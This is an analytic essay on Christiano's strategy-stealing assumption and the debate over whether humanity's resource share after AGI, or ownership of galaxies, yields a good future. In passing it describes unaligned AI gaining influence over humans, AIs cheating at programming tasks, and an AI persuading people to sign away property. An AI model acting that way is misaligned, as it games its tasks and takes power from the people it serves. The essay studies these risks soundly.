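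One can ask that question without thinking that the answer settles whether the future is good, just as an economist can forecast a country's share of world income without claiming that the country will spend it well. The list shows that the post covers more than a technical specification would, but not that Christiano had a theory of value in mind.

### Dai's question about the word "assumption"

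Wei Dai raised something close to this problem with Christiano directly. In his first comment under *The strategy-stealing assumption*, he wrote that the word "assumption" in the title kept making him think Christiano was taking a proposition for granted and deriving consequences from it. The real claim seemed to him to be a recommendation that people work on making the proposition true.

Dai thought this recommendation depended on strategy-stealing getting people most of what they "really" want if the assumption is true, and on the assumption not being too hard to make true. If either condition fails, he wrote, it would make more sense to work on something else, such as gaining enough of an advantage to stop anyone from creating unaligned AI, or persuading the world's governments to do so together. He later added that he could see why Christiano had called it an assumption, since Taylor's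 argument needs it, but thought "goal" or "framework" might be better in the long run.

Christiano replied that he had imagined the strategy-stealing assumption as something to assume for the sake of an argument. For instance, he might defend an alignment scheme by saying, "Under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would result in an OK outcome." He had been trying to write up a different argument that used the assumption. After spending some time working out what the assumption was, he decided that it might interest people on its own. The other argument had not yet appeared. He agreed that the research goal of making the assumption true needed a better name.

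Assuming strategy-stealing would let researchers study whether an AI tries to do what its users want, while setting aside the many other ways people could lose influence. An engineer might similarly ignore friction when checking whether a machine could work. She can discard a design that fails even without friction, but she still has to deal with friction if the design works. On this account, the assumption is part of a method for evaluating AI designs, as the benchmark reading claims.

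Christiano's example sentence ends with "an OK outcome", but an alignment scheme together with matched influence isn't enough for that. Dai replied to this sentence by asking whether the assumption covers only flexible influence or also an acceptable outcome. He guessed that Christiano meant the stronger version here, and suggested separate names for the two.

Christiano had not answered by September 2025, although he replied to many of Dai's other comments. His silence proves little, since he had said elsewhere in the discussion that he wouldn't have much time for it. Still, Dai's guess is the natural way to read Christiano's sentence. If "OK outcome" has its ordinary meaning, the example needs the stronger assumption.

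### The premise that value follows share

Written out in full, the argument from the starting 99% to a good future looks like this:

1. Humans begin with 99% of the world's resources, and unaligned AI begins with 1%.
2. For any strategy the AI could use to shape the long run, a similarly sized group of humans has one that would gain similar flexible influence.
3. Humans can therefore expect about 99% of long-run influence.
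4. People use their influence for things that are good, and the value of the future is proportional to the influence they have.
5. The future can therefore be expected to have about 99% of the value that it could have had.

The benchmark tests whether an AI design makes the second statement true. The third then follows if the total is fixed and the game is symmetric. The fourth is the premise that value follows share, and no competition between AI systems could test it. One commentator on the post noticed that the argument relied heavily on this premise. The commentator wrote that whether humans should accept 99% of the achievable value is a question for moral philosophy, and that Christiano had assumed for his analysis that they should.

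Calling value "proportional" to humanity's share is a strong claim, because the total also depends on what the AI does with the rest. Suppose humans get 99 of 100 galaxies, and each human galaxy has a value of 1. If the AI fills the last galaxy with worthless paperclips, the total is 99. If it fills that galaxy with suffering that has a value of −200, the total is −101, which is worse than an empty universe. The human share is 99% in both cases. Christiano's remark that agents may care about what others do with their part of the universe fits badly with adding up value in proportion to shares.

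Humans might also keep their share by causing harm that the share doesn't reflect. Dai suggested that the best strategy for gaining resources might involve enormous numbers of suffering subroutines, which are parts of a computation that can themselves suffer. Humans with aligned AI could refuse to copy this strategy and fall behind, as Carlsmith fears. They could also copy it and keep all the influence that the benchmark requires, but they would then be responsible for a great deal of suffering. Dai added that an unaligned AI might cause the suffering deliberately, so that humans couldn't copy its strategy. Christiano said it wasn't clear to him whether this was possible.

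Another of Dai's examples concerns what the share consists of. An unaligned AI might use up resources valuable for human goals to get resources valuable for its own. If aligned AI copied this, people might discover what they wanted only after it had traded away the things they needed. Dai withdrew the example in the same comment, because Christiano had described his approach as an interim solution, meant to avoid losing influence until people could do something better, perhaps within 1,000 years and before they had access to most of the universe's resources. This interim purpose answers the objection if the irreversible trades come later. It also supports the benchmark reading, since people don't usually plan to replace an ideal.

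Dai also doubted that people could safely put off their decisions at all. Some decisions may have to come early, measured by how much thinking has been done rather than by date. He linked this to "commitment races", in which each party wants to commit to a bargaining position before the others do. If such decisions matter enough, a civilisation that spends its computing power on gathering resources could miss the best moment to make them. It would still hold its 99%, but could no longer do some of the things it might have done with that share.

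Lukas Finnveden thought the danger was narrower. As he understood it, what matters is whether people learn things that affect how they would bargain with other civilisations, not how much computation they do. Working out how to cool computer hardware would be harmless, but studying how distant agents bargain might not be. He allowed that competition with AIs on Earth could teach people something relevant. He suggested that they might then forbid the competing AI to bargain with other worlds, and commit to replacing it later with a naive one that had learned nothing from the competition. Both sides of this exchange are speculative, and Finnveden said so of the last part of his answer. Still, calling influence "flexible" assumes that its holder can wait without losing too much.

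Perhaps the most serious doubt is whether people will use their influence well even if they have time. Dai worried that aligned AIs might corrupt human values without meaning to. The AIs could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. They could offer temptations like much stronger versions of today's video games, or produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments in response to sincere requests for help with moral philosophy.

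Christiano sketched a possible argument that this risk is large. Human values may be very sensitive to changes in the environment, and change may be fast, so the shift within a single generation could perhaps halve the value of the future. Humans who kept a 99% share throughout would then have 49.5% of the value they could have had. Christiano didn't commit himself to the number, but the calculation shows that corrupted values can do as much damage as a falling share, and the benchmark measures only the share.

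How much damage corruption does may also depend on what values are. Dai pointed out that if people have true or normative values, using the universe for anything else is a very great loss. If people only have preferences about how their values should change, a failure is less serious. The values that prevail would still be their own, even if they hadn't changed in the way people wanted, "so not all is lost". The premise that value follows share is therefore easier to accept for someone who thinks that whatever people end up wanting is good because they want it. Someone who thinks that people can be wrong about what is good also needs an argument that they will find out what is good.

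Christiano didn't think reflection was guaranteed to succeed either. In his exchange with Dai about corrigibility, he said that "what I'd say after some particular idealized process of reflection" might not match a person's actual preferences. The person who emerged could be selfish and have values opposed to the original person's, and perhaps no process would avoid such failures. He usually claimed only that such a process is the best way anyone can hope to find to capture what people want.

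### What Christiano thought a good future needs

Two of his essays address the premise more directly. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), which he cites in the post when he discusses long-term preferences, Christiano compared two stories he often heard. In the first, decision-makers want good lives for themselves, and they bargain with each other and create a world that is good to live in. In the second, some future people are altruists with values broadly like his, and they use their influence to make the world better.

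Somebody who believes the first story should care about whether markets and governments work well and whether people know what makes them happy. Somebody who believes the second should care more about what future people will value and how much influence the altruists among them will have.

The essay also contains an early form of the strategy-stealing idea. Christiano thought many people were wrong to expect natural selection to remove altruism in the long run and leave only the ruthlessly self-interested. Anyone who cares about the future, whatever they value, has a reason to survive and gather resources first. An altruist can do this as well as an egoist, and can spend the proceeds on other people later. He expected the future to be more altruistic than the present.

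In this essay, a share of influence is valuable because of who holds it. If altruists keep their share, a corresponding part of the future goes to altruistic ends. If there are few altruists, a good future depends on self-interested people bargaining their way to it, which may not help anyone who has nothing to bargain with. Christiano's later essay on moral public goods, which many people want to exist but nobody would pay for alone, gives a further reason to think that how people combine their shares matters as well as the total.

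In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), Christiano presents alignment even more clearly as one step towards a broader goal. By deliberation he means people thinking about what they want, learning about the world, talking to each other and resolving their disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He fears that competition will decide what people believe and what kind of people they become, because it favours whatever helps them win.

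Everybody could agree to pause the competition while they deliberate, but this seems hard to arrange. Christiano instead proposes that AI systems compete on people's behalf by gathering flexible influence, while the people themselves work out what they want. If the AIs were competent enough to shield people from the competition, the results of their deliberation shouldn't depend too much on it.

In two imagined worlds, humans end a century of competition with the same 99% of influence. In one, their AIs did the competing while people argued, changed their minds and raised children in reasonable safety. In the other, people spent the century using AI to persuade each other, and most now believe whichever ideology was best at spreading. The benchmark can't distinguish between these worlds, but by the standard of the 2021 essay, the second has gone badly wrong.

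Christiano needs the benchmark for this plan because people can leave the competition to their AIs only if those AIs keep up. People's conclusions also won't matter much if they can no longer act on them. In his AXRP interview, Christiano described people who build a collective system much more powerful than themselves. Eventually they can't reverse the changes they have made, because almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world don't want them reversed. Keeping a large share of influence protects people against this. In Christiano's picture, that share is one of the conditions for good deliberation, which gives it most of its value.

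### How strong the case is

There is strong evidence that Christiano offered the resource-share criterion as a benchmark and not as an ideal. The passages on generational change and lotteries are the hardest to reconcile with the broad reading, because in them he accepts losing or gambling large shares and asks only whether he can trust the people and procedures involved. The 2021 essay is weaker evidence of what he meant in 2019, since he might have changed his mind. But the 2013 essay already treats influence as valuable for what its holders would do with it, so there is little sign of a change.

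The evidence that Christiano kept the two ideas apart in 2019 is much weaker. He moves from influence to things humans like within two paragraphs, and from influence to "an OK outcome" within a single sentence. He most likely believed that people with enough time, safety and influence would mostly use their influence well, and didn't think a post about competition was the place to defend this. That is still a substantial belief, and anyone who takes the 99% as good news has to share it. So does anyone who goes further than he does and proposes to make the future good by giving people property rights in it.

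## What critics object to in treating the future as owned property

Since the end of 2025, writers on AI have argued about whether people will one day own galaxies. They often misunderstand each other because they use the language of shares for three different ideas. The first is a test, drawn from the strategy-stealing argument, of whether people lose influence by using aligned AI. The second is a forecast that property rights will survive advanced AI, so that people who hold the right assets today will own a corresponding part of the future. The third is a proposal that ownership should decide who shapes the future, or at least that it would do so better than the realistic alternatives.

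Someone can accept the test, the forecast or the proposal without accepting the other two. The test concerns flexible influence, which includes weapons and loyal allies as well as legal titles, so someone can use it while expecting all company shares to become worthless. An economist can make the forecast and be appalled by it. Someone else might support the proposal because they doubt the forecast and think property will survive only if many powerful people have a stake in it.

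### The forecast that capital will inherit everything

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the most detailed version of the forecast. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital, which means everything productive apart from labour, has so far needed workers, and extra tools are of little use without more people to use them. When the rich accumulated more capital, each extra unit earned less and wages rose, which limited inequality.

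Robots that could do any job would remove this limit, because new machines would not need people to run them. Owners of capital have historically received 20% to 40% of national income in developed countries. That share would rise towards 100%, and incomes would become as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for American wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for ownership of public company stock. The highest Gini coefficient recorded for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

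Inequality would keep growing from there if some owners saved more than others, just as an unaligned AI gains on humans who keep spending on the present. Trammell and Patel conclude in their essay that almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, saved the most and took the investment risks that pay best in the long run, or to their heirs. When Patel shared the essay, he described the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors "controlling all the galaxies".

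These objections all concern how humans would divide their own share. Humanity could keep 99% of the world's resources forever while the Gini coefficient within that 99% rose towards 1.

Trammell and Patel don't want this to happen. They recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, which governments would have to coordinate internationally because owners could otherwise move new investment abroad. If capital earned 100% a year, a tax rise in one of two equal countries could leave the other with at least twice as much capital a year later. They also see little reason to keep private property in an automated world unless many people own it. If wide ownership isn't the aim, they write, the state might as well hold all the capital and share the income from it equally.

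### Whether property would survive

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, criticized the forecast in January 2026. He argued that a property right is a record that some power has to enforce, and that advanced AI would overthrow the powers that enforce them now. He imagined a chief executive whose company's AI serves him personally. The board may have the legal right to dismiss him, but he would have no reason to leave. Lermen added that an AI that respected contracts to the letter could still talk people into signing their property away. Multiple AIs might also find it useful to respect one another's property without doing the same for humans.

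Eliezer Yudkowsky compared human legal titles to a claim of ownership written in crayon and waved at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that property had not historically been robust to changes of this size. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought people were consoling themselves in stages, first by believing that their labour would always be valuable and then, after giving that up, by believing the same about their stock in AI companies.

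Kulveit also disputes Trammell and Patel's view that ordinary people could keep some political weight after their labour becomes useless. Trammell and Patel think power can come from being able to cause damage as well as from being needed for production, but Kulveit expects the human share of the capacity for violence to fall to zero along with the human share of capital. People would then have no credible threats left, and would lose control of the state too.

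The blogger Scott Alexander argued that property could survive, as one scenario among many. He agreed that if AI is misaligned, nobody gets anything. But companies already train their AI to follow a written specification that tells it to, for example, serve users well and obey the law. He thinks an executive who secretly rewrote the specification to serve himself would have to get past the alignment team, the shareholders and the government. If AIs still followed such a specification once they became much more capable than humans, and nobody had time to redesign society in the meantime, money might stay valuable. Alexander doesn't think rule by the rich is likely, and in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* he calls it "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and abundance for everyone.

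Critics replied that current AIs still cheat at programming tasks, so they don't reliably follow their specifications. Alexander answered that he was describing how AIs are aligned to the extent that they are, and that if people survive, it may be because this method eventually works. A harder problem for his scenario is that a few executives, engineers and officials write the specification, so ordinary shareholders' stock will be worth a galaxy only if those few choose to honour it. They might, since existing ownership is an obvious rule for dividing things up when people disagree, but they could just as easily agree to split everything among themselves.

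The forecast also assumes that the owners stay human. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that if the law lets AIs own property, the essay's reasoning implies that they would end up owning the world. An AI can reinvest everything it earns, work without breaks and avoid dividing its estate among children. Humans would keep the galaxies only if the AIs doing the investing were aligned with the human owners or a government were strong enough to forbid AI ownership.

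These replies make the forecast look improbable as a general prediction, though Alexander's narrower claim that property could survive is hard to rule out. They do little to weaken the benchmark, which counts influence of every kind. An AI that earned its user a fortune while a rival took control of the power stations would fail the benchmark if courts stopped working. But Christiano's example of an AI that makes money and keeps its user in charge of the company does depend on other people honouring the user's ownership. If nobody will, money is no longer flexible influence, and the aligned AI has to gain something its user can hold without a court's help.

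### The proposal to let everyone buy in

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a model that does rely on property. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever humans can do. Bostrom suggests that one or more companies develop it under government regulation, that people and governments worldwide buy shares in them, and that the host government commit to not seizing the companies. He expects wide ownership to protect the companies, because powerful people would have their own money in them. Rival countries could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% each, which might make them a little less eager to race.

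Bostrom compares open investment with nationalisation by the United States, which has 4.2% of the world's population. If every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, the global Gini coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the figure for global stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment comes out slightly more equal. He favours nationalisation in the first figure by assuming that Americans would control the project equally. The second figure favours his own proposal if one cares about control, because the shares in his example carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If a company had a billion one-vote shares and a million 1,000-vote shares, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would get half the votes but only 0.1% of the profits. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely.

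He also admits that people in poorer countries would have very little influence per person, and calls this unfortunate, but he replies that a secret national project or a privately held company would probably give them even less. A project run by the United Nations would include more people, but he doubts that those who now hold power would agree to it in time. He intends the model mainly for the period before superintelligence, after which people may have to rethink governance altogether. But he also says that the model might shape the starting conditions for whatever follows.

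Wei Dai objected that the plan seems to legitimise giving founders and early investors of AI companies extra influence over the universe, or at least enormous wealth. He thinks these people have made human extinction more likely. He declined an invitation to invest in the AI company Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation because he didn't want to encourage another company to join the race. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, estimates in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* that the investment would by now have returned more than 400 times the original stake, enough to turn $10,000 into $4 million. Under a system that gives votes to wealth, Dai's refusal would leave him with less influence over the outcome he was worried about.

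A defender of the plan answered that there should be a presumption against taking money from people who invested under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily. For example, an extra 10% tax on incomes above a trillion dollars would be compatible with open investment, while a tax near 100% would not. This reply answers the complaint about the size of the windfall better than the one about who receives it. Dai also saw his dilemma as a counterexample to strategy-stealing, since he can't copy a move he considers wrong. That part of his objection does bear on the benchmark, because it is one of Carlsmith's cases in which good values compete badly.

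In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The forecasting group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, the scenario's epilogue distributes claims to space broadly and then lets people sell them, so that wealth from before AGI turns into permanent ownership of galaxies. The critique compares this with Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few people within a decade.

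The same critique argues that such a plan would do harm before anyone reached space. If people expect to keep whatever they hold when AGI arrives, they have a reason to take reckless bets and to oppose safety measures that might delay a payout. Bostrom expects wide investment to calm the race. Both effects are possible, because people who can buy in have less to fear from a rival's success, but a deadline for buying in makes the years before it more frantic. Removing the deadline would preserve more of the calming effect Bostrom expects.

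The critique suggests forbidding people to sell or mortgage their shares of space, as many countries forbid the sale of organs. It also suggests allocating only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and leaving each more distant shell to a later civic process. This would settle very little at first, since if matter were spread evenly, the first 1,000 light-years would hold a thousandth of what lies within 10,000.

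### Ownership and autonomy

Ngo lists the idea of owning galaxies among those he thinks come from relying too heavily on economics, but leaves readers to infer the criticism from his general argument. He defines autonomy as, roughly, the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile, and applies it to families, communities and nations as well as individuals. Economists tend to study small changes in ordinary conditions, whereas political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. A tyrant who occasionally executes someone for disloyalty can control a whole society, because people start punishing dissidents to prove their own loyalty.

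Galaxies could work the same way. If a million people each owned one and a single company's AI enforced all their titles, every owner could ordinarily do as they liked. But the company could take back any galaxy, and because everyone would know this, the owners would be careful about what they built and whom they criticised. They would not be independent in Ngo's sense, even if the company never confiscated anything and ownership was formally spread among a million people.

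Ngo still supports strong property rights. He regards them as a line that people can agree to defend against an expanding state, and thinks that recurring taxes on things people already own would weaken it. He worries that a land value tax would force a community that runs a cheap meeting place to earn as much as a business on the same site or move out. His argument therefore counts against both the forecast's picture of secure owners and the capital tax that Trammell and Patel want. They would answer that without the tax, few people would have property left to defend. Neither side has an easy way to stop a few people from owning everything without giving somebody the power to take property away.

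### Five objections that assume property survives

Even if every legal title lasted for ever, there would be reasons to object to a future in which shares settled everything.

A figure for humanity's total share leaves out how humans divide it. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* makes this objection most forcefully, by measuring the stakes in years of life. People soon tire of bigger mansions, but energy can keep a person alive and thinking for a time roughly proportional to the amount. Somebody with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as somebody with one. Bostrom notes that one owner of 1,000 galaxies could give every living person ten solar systems by parting with 0.1% of the galaxies. Those people would be rich by today's standards, but by the critique's standard their early deaths would still be deaths from poverty.

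Some choices affect every owner and need a single policy. If it is possible to set off vacuum decay, the collapse of empty space that Greenblatt mentioned, owners can't each set their own rules for experiments that might cause it. With 100 billion settled star systems and a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster in each per century, the chance of losing everything would be nearly 10% a century. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, from the research organisation Forethought, discusses putting superintelligent surveillance on every spacecraft, because owners trading across a galaxy could otherwise cheat each other for millions of years before the news spread. Somebody would have to write that system's rules, which would bind every owner. Nobody in the ownership debate seems to have stated this general objection, but it follows from such cases.

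Some goods exist only as shared practices, so dividing up all the world's resources would not give anyone a share of them. A language needs people who speak it, and a court's authority depends on the habit of accepting its verdicts, which buying the courthouse doesn't create. Ngo comes closest to this objection. He says economists find national identity and social trust hard to describe, although both strongly predict whether a country will prosper. His point is about what economics misses, and one can go further and say that people value some of these practices for their own sake.

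Weighting influence by wealth gives people an unequal say in decisions. Dai objects that the rule rewards people for conduct he considers harmful, and it would also reward luck and inheritance. Bostrom's concession about poorer countries raises the same problem of inequality. Giving each dollar a vote would be open to this objection even if everyone started with the same number of dollars, since people who spent or lost theirs would also lose their votes. Bostrom suggests that charities or governments could hold shares for people who can't afford any, though this depends on how such bodies make decisions.

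People without shares have no say. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall. Future people, animals and any AI systems that might come to have interests of their own can't buy stock either. *Carving up the future* warns that the groups in power may quickly negotiate terms for the long-term future that would be very hard to reverse and would bind everyone who was absent. Bostrom notes that citizens without stock could still vote, protest, boycott a company or refuse to work for it. These powers are real now, but full automation would weaken most of them, because a strike can't hurt a company that doesn't need workers. His answer therefore works better for the intermediate period than for what comes after it.

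### Two futures that both pass

The resource-share criterion rules out little, since two very different imaginary futures would both meet it. In one, a single person holds all of humanity's 99%. In the other, eight billion people hold equal parts of it, with no government, court or assembly that includes them all. In both, the owners have perfectly aligned AI that competes as well as any rival, and the unaligned AI still has its 1% after a million years.

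Both futures meet the criterion and the benchmark, since humans still have their 99%. The objections apply to them quite differently:

| Objection | One person holds the 99% | Equal shares, no common institution |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution among humans | As unequal as it can be | No complaint |
| Choices about the whole | The owner decides for everyone | Nobody can decide |
| Shared practices | Survive if the owner allows it | Survive only in groups that form by themselves |
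| Influence weighted by wealth | One fortune outweighs all other people | Equal until people start to trade |
| People without shares | Everyone except the owner | Future people, animals and perhaps AI systems |

Dividing the property equally removes the worst features of the first future but creates a new problem. A sole owner could forbid dangerous experiments everywhere in human territory. Among eight billion equal owners, any one could refuse to ban them and put everyone at risk, and no majority could overrule that owner. So the critics' case is only partly about inequality, and a tax that made every fortune equal would answer only that part. The ban on selling shares would keep holdings equal, but nobody in the second future has the authority to enforce it either.

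The objections about distribution, wealth and people without shares concern which humans hold influence. They apply to the proposal and to anyone who treats a 99% share as an ideal of the good future. They don't apply to the benchmark, because a good test of AI designs wouldn't fail a design just because a billionaire was using it. They also don't refute the forecast, because things that nobody should want can still happen. Trammell and Patel make the forecast partly as a warning and share the worry about distribution. Refuting the forecast takes arguments about power, like Lermen's and Kulveit's.

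The objection about choices that concern the whole does apply to the benchmark, which scores a design by how much influence its users gain and so treats influence as a quantity. If a rival with 1% of the world's resources can destroy the world, the humans with the other 99% don't have 99% of the influence over whether it survives. Two designs could earn the same score even if one guarded against that rival far better. A tester could measure the chance of catastrophe separately, but would then be conceding that the share alone is not enough.

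Shared practices cause a similar but smaller problem. An aligned AI could make money for its users by filing thousands of lawsuits, all of them legal, until the courts are so slow that people stop using them. The users gain as much as their rival does, so the design passes the benchmark. But they also lose a way of settling disputes, which may matter more to them than the money. The benchmark doesn't count this loss because the courts weren't part of anyone's share.

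## The reply that share-holders can pool their resources

People who miss the courts could pay for new ones. A defender of the resource-share criterion can say much the same about most of the critics' complaints, because holders of flexible influence can use it for anything. Share-holders who want a parliament, a safety agency or an income for the poor can pool their resources and create one. The reply draws mostly on Christiano's own writing, and it rests on four premises:

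1. Share-holders can spend flexible influence on anything, including institutions that they run together.
2. Enough of them want such institutions.
3. Those who want them can coordinate to pay for them.
4. What they pay for is what the critics wanted.

If all of this is true, property is only a starting point from which people can reach whatever collective arrangements they like. The last premise is a separate matter, since people might fund a parliament that gives its largest donors most of the votes. But that problem arises only if people fund a parliament in the first place.

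### Rules for a shared fund

Humans can't merge their goals as easily as unaligned AIs might, so they need another way to control what they produce together. *The strategy-stealing assumption* suggests several.

Share-holders can divide the proceeds fairly and negotiate afterwards about pooling them. If ten families open a mine, each takes a tenth of the profits, and then they can discuss whether to build a hospital. They don't have to agree about the hospital before the mine opens, but they may never build one.

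The families can hold a lottery for the whole fund, as the 99 human groups might. This suits projects that need more than a tenth of the money to start, as long as the families agree before the draw on what the winner will owe the others.

Share-holders who pool their resources can let members vote to overrule certain uses of the fund. If ten families own a mine together, one family might manage it and make the ordinary decisions, while any six can vote to stop that family from selling explosives to a warlord. The families don't need to share a goal to do this, but they do need to agree on what they won't allow.

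Share-holders can also delegate, by giving different kinds of authority to different AI systems or by relying on people they all trust. For example, one AI might invest the profits, another might check the accounts, and a retired judge might settle disputes.

Companies, cooperatives and governments already use versions of these arrangements, so people can clearly turn resources into institutions. But Christiano notes that many of the procedures work much better among people who expect to have similar preferences, or who trust each other to be basically cooperative. Otherwise a member might demand concessions in return for not doing something terrible with their part of the fund, or with all of it if they win the lottery. Eight billion strangers might not meet this condition, even if ten neighbouring families would.

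The rules can also favour some members over others. Christiano imagines a parliament with obscure procedures that a skilful member can use to advance one set of values, in ways that people with other values can't copy. A group gets some protection by keeping the option of setting up a different parliament, but he isn't sure it would be enough.

Once people have spent money on an institution, they can no longer use it for something else, and the institution may develop its own agenda. If effective institutions are easier to build around some values than others, they will slowly shift influence towards those values. Christiano worries about this less than about AI alignment, because he thinks institutions are much weaker than people. A company with 10,000 employees may be smarter than any of them, but it uses most of its influence to earn wages and dividends for humans. Bureaucracies are also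 bad at defending themselves, though one staffed by capable AI might be better at it.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

The idea that people could build any kind of society on individual rights is older than the AI debate. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defended a minimal state, which protects people's rights and does little else. He admitted in the preface that such a state might seem "pale and unexciting", and he turned to utopian thought to see whether the minimal state could inspire anyone.

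Nozick answered that a minimal state is a framework in which people can try out many utopias. The chapter on this idea in the Fraser Institute's guide to Nozick, *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), begins with how much people differ. Nozick names several dozen figures, among them Socrates, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Frank Sinatra, and asks whether one kind of life is best for all of them. If it isn't, no single society will be either. So the state should let anyone found a community on any terms, as long as nobody has to join or stay. Even if one kind of community were best for everybody, he thought people would have to discover it by trying things, because no planner could work it out in advance.

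The communities can be organized differently from the framework. One might hold all its property in common, like a kibbutz, and another might make a particular form of worship central to public life. Nozick even allows that there might be no functioning capitalist institutions, although the framework permits them. This strongly supports the premise that shares can fund institutions, since share-holders could begin with highly individualist rules and all end up living in communes without anyone having broken a rule.

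Critics have replied that in practice Nozick's framework would produce something like capitalism before the welfare state. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* discusses the view of the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who denies that the framework is equivalent to the minimal state. Either way, Nozick's communities depend on someone who can stop them from attacking each other and make them let members leave. Eight billion owners with no common institution would have nobody to do this.

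A right to leave a community also makes public goods harder to fund, because people can benefit from them without contributing. The Fraser Institute's example of a voluntary association is a gym, whose members pay their dues because membership is worth it to them. A gym can turn away anyone who doesn't pay, and a community can fund a school or a swimming pool in the same way. But if the community ends poverty or makes a region of space safe, even people who refused to contribute get what they wanted.

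(Nozick also tells a mocking story in which people sell shares in themselves until they have created a democratic state, but that story is about what pooling would produce.)

### A thousand nobles and a million peasants

Christiano's 2020 essay on moral public goods, such as an end to extreme poverty, shows how badly voluntary giving can work even when everybody cares about the result.

He imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, so the nobles together receive about 90% of all income. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so doubling anyone's income adds the same amount to their welfare. Each noble cares roughly as much about themselves as about all the peasants combined.

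Suppose that a peasant earns 1 coin a year and a noble earns 10,000. The noble's satisfaction is then

ln(own income) + the average of ln(income) over all peasants.

If one noble gives away a tenth of their income, they keep 9,000 coins, and the first term falls by 0.105. Each peasant receives a thousandth of a coin, which raises the second term by 0.001. The noble therefore loses about a hundred times as much as they gain. Christiano reaches the same ratio more directly, since a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any particular peasant than about themselves.

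If all thousand nobles give up a tenth, each of them loses the same 0.105. But the peasants now receive a million coins, which doubles their incomes and raises the second term by 0.693. Every noble and every peasant is better off by their own standards.

If the nobles pay a fraction t of their incomes in tax and the peasants share the money equally, a noble has 10,000(1 − t) coins and a peasant has 1 + 10t. A noble's satisfaction is highest when (1 − t)(1 + 10t) is highest, so the nobles' favourite tax rate is t = 0.45.

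| Tax on nobles | Noble's income | Peasant's income | Noble's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 1 | 9.21 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 2 | 9.80 |
| 45% | 5,500 | 5.5 | 10.32 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 9.21 |

Christiano writes that the nobles prefer a 90% income tax, redistributed equally. This is true only if the alternative is no tax, and even then the preference is slight at most. With the tax in the table, a noble is exactly as satisfied at 90% as with no tax. If the peasants pay the tax too and everyone receives an equal payment, the noble's satisfaction rises by less than 0.01. Under both schemes, the nobles like a rate of about 45% best. At that rate each group has 5.5 million coins, which fits Christiano's remark that the tax is a good deal for the nobles until the two groups' total incomes are roughly equal. He thinks the argument supports redistribution at a level like 50%, give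 or take 20 points, but not at a level like 99%.

Goodwill won't keep the nobles paying the 45%. If one noble stops while the others continue, that noble's income rises from 5,500 coins to 10,000, which adds 0.598 to their satisfaction. Each peasant's income falls from 5.5 coins to 5.4955, which lowers the noble's satisfaction by less than 0.001. Every other noble has the same reason to stop. In Nozick's framework, they could all join a community that redistributes income and then leave it, even if they admire what it achieves.

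Christiano used the example against David Friedman, a libertarian economist who had argued that if most people want to feed the hungry, a kind person will do it without a government. Christiano calls coercion "an active ingredient" in the state's ability to feed them. He says anarchists must either find a speculative way to pay for public goods or accept that society will underfund them.

If each share-holder is free to contribute or not, together they will spend too little on institutions, even if every one of them would vote for a rule that made everybody contribute. So a defender of pooling has to show not only that share-holders want institutions and have the money for them, but also that they have some way to bind each other.

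### When the nobles own galaxies

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies Christiano's argument to owners of space. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves, or with something everybody values, such as happy, flourishing civilisations. Everyone values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as the common good, and doesn't care about copies of anyone else.

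Acting alone, each share-holder fills their galaxy with copies. If they all agreed to spend their galaxies on the common good, each would get a million galaxies' worth of it, and would value each of those galaxies a thousandth as much as a galaxy of copies. By everyone's own standards, that is a thousand times better than a single galaxy of copies.

A more detailed version has 10 billion people and $100 trillion, and adds basic needs such as food and shelter, which matter less and less as people get more of them. A dollar's worth of copies is worth 0.025 to the person copied, and a dollar's worth of the common good is worth 0.000000000005 to everyone. The results depend on who owns the money and whether the owners can coordinate:

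| | Basic needs | Copies | Common good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If all 10 billion people each give a dollar to the common good, it is worth 0.05 to each of them, twice as much as a dollar of copies. If only 4 billion gave, it would be worth 0.02, less than a dollar of copies, and they would go back to making copies. In this model, the common good gets nothing unless at least 5 billion people pool their money. The figures are only illustrative. Forethought is quite uncertain about the real ratio, but thinks it plausible that people will value their private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as the shared one.

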